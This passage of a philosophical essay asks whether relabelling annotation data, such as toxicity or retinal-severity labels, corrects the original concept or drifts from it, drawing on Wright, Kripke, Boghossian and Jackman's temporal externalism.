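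### Opinion that reports a fact and opinion that makes one

Crispin Wright asks what explains the match between good judgment and the truth. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) and earlier work, he starts from a formula of roughly this form:

If conditions C hold, then the judge would call x F if and only if x is F.

Suppose the formula holds for some word F. The judges may be right because good conditions help them detect a fact that doesn't depend on their verdict, or x may be F because judges in good conditions would call it F. Both explanations make the ideal verdict correct, so appealing to an idealized labeler doesn't settle which one is true.

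Wright sets strict conditions for saying that opinion makes the fact. We must be able to know the formula without investigating particular cases. We must be able to spell out C without just saying "whatever it takes to be right" and without relying on facts about which things are F. There must also be no better explanation of why the formula holds.

Colour may meet these conditions, because we can describe a normal observer in good light without first settling which things are red. Shape seems not to meet them. To judge whether a large object is square, an observer may have to look at it from several sides, and the judgement is reliable only if the object keeps its shape meanwhile. The description of good viewing conditions then already relies on a fact about shape.

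Three labels come out differently.

| Label | What good judges report | What their opinion might make true |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe" retinal disease | How many haemorrhages there are | Perhaps where "severe" begins, if the definition is silent |
| "Offensive" | What the speaker meant and how people reacted | Perhaps whether the remark is offensive |
| "Planet" | Pluto's size, orbit and neighbours | Little, although a vote can change the definition |

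Whether a retina has a haemorrhage doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. But where the official definition doesn't say how many haemorrhages count as severe, the profession's settled opinion might make a grade correct. A decision by three specialists in one project is hardly the settled opinion of the profession.

"Offensive" is the best candidate for a label that is true because people think it is, although anyone who believes a whole society can be wrong about what is offensive will reject even this example. If opinion does make the label true, it matters whose opinion counts. Suppose a remark was offensive in 2020 because informed readers in 2020 would have found it offensive. Individual annotators could still have mislabeled it, for example because they saw it without its context. But the informed readers of 2020 could not all have been wrong, so if informed readers in 2026 disagree with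 them, the later readers are applying a different standard or judging the remark for a different audience.

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union, the body that names objects in space, voted for a definition under which a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto has not, so it no longer counted as a planet. The astronomers adopted a rule rather than judging Pluto by an existing one, so this isn't a case of good judgment making something true in Wright's sense. "Pluto is a planet" is false under the new definition, but that doesn't show that an astronomer who said it in 1930 was mistaken, unless the meaning of "planet" already included the orbit requirement or was left to later science to settle.

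### Can past use fix any future case?

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a more radical doubt. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant another function, "quus", for which

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 the answer that fits what they meant earlier. Remembering an explicit rule doesn't settle this, because the same question arises about what they meant by the words of the rule.

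The same trick works with labels. Every toxicity label from 2020 fits the standard "rude and likely to make people leave", but also fits "rude and likely to make people leave if posted before 2021, and an attack on a group if posted later". Nobody had the odd standard in mind, but few annotators would have been thinking explicitly about comments from later years either.

One reply is that the annotators would have called a later personal insult toxic if someone had shown it to them. But what people would say isn't always what their meaning requires, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit can still mean addition by "plus". A natural fix is to count only what the annotators would say in ideal conditions.

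Paul Boghossian objected to that repair in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989). Whether a person applies a word correctly depends on their other beliefs, and endlessly many false beliefs could lead them to misapply it. An annotator may misjudge a comment because they think the writer is a child, the thread is a comedy contest or a word is a misprint. No list of ideal conditions can exclude all such beliefs one by one. Excluding "any belief that would lead to a mistake" would be circular, like defining an ideal judge by the judge's verdicts.

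This is a serious problem for a theory that explains meaning in terms of what ideal judges would say. It is less serious for someone who assumes that the annotators of 2020 meant something definite and asks what follows. Kripke's sceptical argument also gives no reason to doubt one relabel more than another, because it would leave the answer to 68 + 57 as unsettled as whether a comment is an insult.

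Waismann's point about open texture is more limited. Shapiro and Roberts argue that open texture needn't lead to scepticism about meaning in general, unless one insists that meaning and the facts together must settle every possible case. A word is clear enough for communication if it is well defined where people use it. On this view, an engineer can treat the original concept as settled for familiar insults and still doubt that it covers a form of abuse nobody had imagined.

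### Temporal externalism

So far, both sides have assumed that if an early concept settled a case, it did so at the time. Jackman questions this. If a word's meaning can depend on earlier speakers, as Kripke holds, and on other members of the community, as Burge holds, he sees no good reason to exclude later speakers. On this view, called temporal externalism, "Grant's zebra" meant only the Kenyan type in 1820 because naturalists later came to use the name only for that type, although nothing that had happened by 1820 settled its meaning.

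Jackman describes this in terms of possible histories that share a past and branch after 1820. In one, the name "Grant's zebra" stayed with the zebras in Kenya, which have striped feet. In another, it came to cover the whole species, including the zebras in Zimbabwe, which don't have striped feet. "Grant's zebra has striped feet", said in 1820, is therefore true in the first history and false in the second. "Grant's zebra has stripes" is true in both, so its truth was already settled in 1820.

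Jackman answers the objection that the future would have to cause the past by saying that the relation isn't causal. If someone buys a lottery ticket that wins five days later, it is true that they bought the winning ticket, but the draw didn't change the earlier purchase. Another objection is that people wouldn't know what they meant. He answers that they face the same problem if meaning depends on chemistry or on experts they have never met.

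These replies work only for someone who already accepts the views of Putnam, Kripke and Burge, as Jackman acknowledges. Wilson himself wanted to limit the evidence for a word's extension to what people could reasonably extrapolate from the community's practice at the time. Other critics say the theory conflicts with ordinary practice. *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (Jackman 2005) answers that they confuse how people actually interpret past speakers with what people believe about meaning in general. *Temporal Externalism* (2003) rejects Jessica Brown's objection that the theory has implausible consequences for how biologists and others who classify things gain knowledge.

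A more important objection for relabels is that the theory might turn every change into a correction. English speakers once used "girl" for children of both sexes, and the narrower use that came later surely doesn't make those earlier speakers wrong. Jackman agrees, and says later use can settle an earlier meaning only if it develops in a direction that was already open. The result must preserve enough of the community's firmly held beliefs and applications, and no rival may preserve significantly more of them.

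Suppose 100 comments had clear, firmly held labels in 2020, and a community could settle on any of three readings of "toxic".

| Reading | Old labels preserved | Open in 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Rude, and likely to make most readers leave | 97 | yes |
| Rude, and likely to make the person addressed leave | 96 | yes |
| An attack on a group | 62 | no |

Jackman gives no numerical threshold, and beliefs about toxicity would count as well as labels. The sarcastic remark from the beginning, "Well, that's certainly one way to raise a child", might drive away the parent it addresses but few other readers. The old detector labelled it toxic and the new one non-toxic. If the community settles on judging toxicity by the effect on most readers, the old label was false all along and the relabel is a correction. If it settles on the effect on the person addressed, the relabel is a new error.

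The same theory does not support relabelling "You write like a drunk toddler. Give up." as non-toxic. Only the group-based reading requires that change, and accepting that reading would mean abandoning too many of the old labels. This relabelling is drift, as with "girl", even if everyone now endorses the new label.

On temporal externalism, an endorsed change can therefore be a correction in an undetermined case, because the endorsement helps determine what the original concept was. But five adjudicators are not a linguistic community, so their verdict has this effect only if it becomes part of how people go on using the word, which nobody can know on the day of the vote. If two platforms later settle on different readings, Jackman would say that the original word had no determinate meaning on this point, since neither platform is entitled to decide what the word meant in their shared past.

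### Would another order have reversed the verdict?

Edwin's story suggests testing a relabel that everyone endorses by asking whether the same community would have endorsed the opposite label just as confidently if it had seen the cases in a different order. Both orders have to start from the same original practice and end with the same evidence. Disagreement halfway through isn't enough, because people would have seen different evidence at that point.

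How naturalists classified the zebras of Zimbabwe probably depended on where they went first. Those who started in Zimbabwe concluded that the zebras there weren't Grant's zebras. If they had followed the herds south from Kenya instead, they would probably have concluded just as firmly that the zebras were. Either way, they would have ended up knowing the same facts about stripes and interbreeding.

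As long as the patient defers to doctors who use "arthritis" only for joints, he ends up withdrawing his claim that he has arthritis in his thigh. He would do so even if he had asked about his thigh before his wrists, or read a medical dictionary before seeing the doctor. The members of McKinsey's imagined community reach the opposite verdict, but they aren't a counterexample because they used the word differently from the start.

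If judges would have been just as confident of the opposite label, their confidence isn't good evidence that the original concept required the one they chose. This doesn't prove that the concept left the case undetermined, because judges can have a definite concept and still lose track of it, as the order effects on philosophers' judgments suggest. If a biopsy or a recalculation gives the answer, the fact that they would have been equally confident of the opposite shows only that they were unreliable. Without an outside check, it is reasonable to suspect that they decided the case rather than discovered the answer. A temporal externalist can add that the actual order of events may still have made the label true, but the judges' confidence didn't show this in advance.

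If adjudicators would reach the same label by a different route, such as reading the cases in another order, that rules out one kind of accident and makes the discovery view more plausible. It doesn't establish a correction by itself, because every route may lead to the same mistake or the same new concept. Suppose a platform's policy tells all its moderators to reserve "toxic" for attacks on groups. They will relabel the toddler comment as non-toxic whatever order they read the comments in, but the change will still be drift.

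Engineers can try a small version of the test, although nobody can rerun a community's history. They can train two groups of new judges on the original instructions and examples, show both groups the same later cases in different orders, and ask for verdicts only after both have seen all the cases. Suppose that 36 of 40 judges in one group call a disputed comment toxic and 35 of 40 in the other call it non-toxic, all of them sure of their answer. Either group's majority, seen alone, would have looked like strong support for its label.
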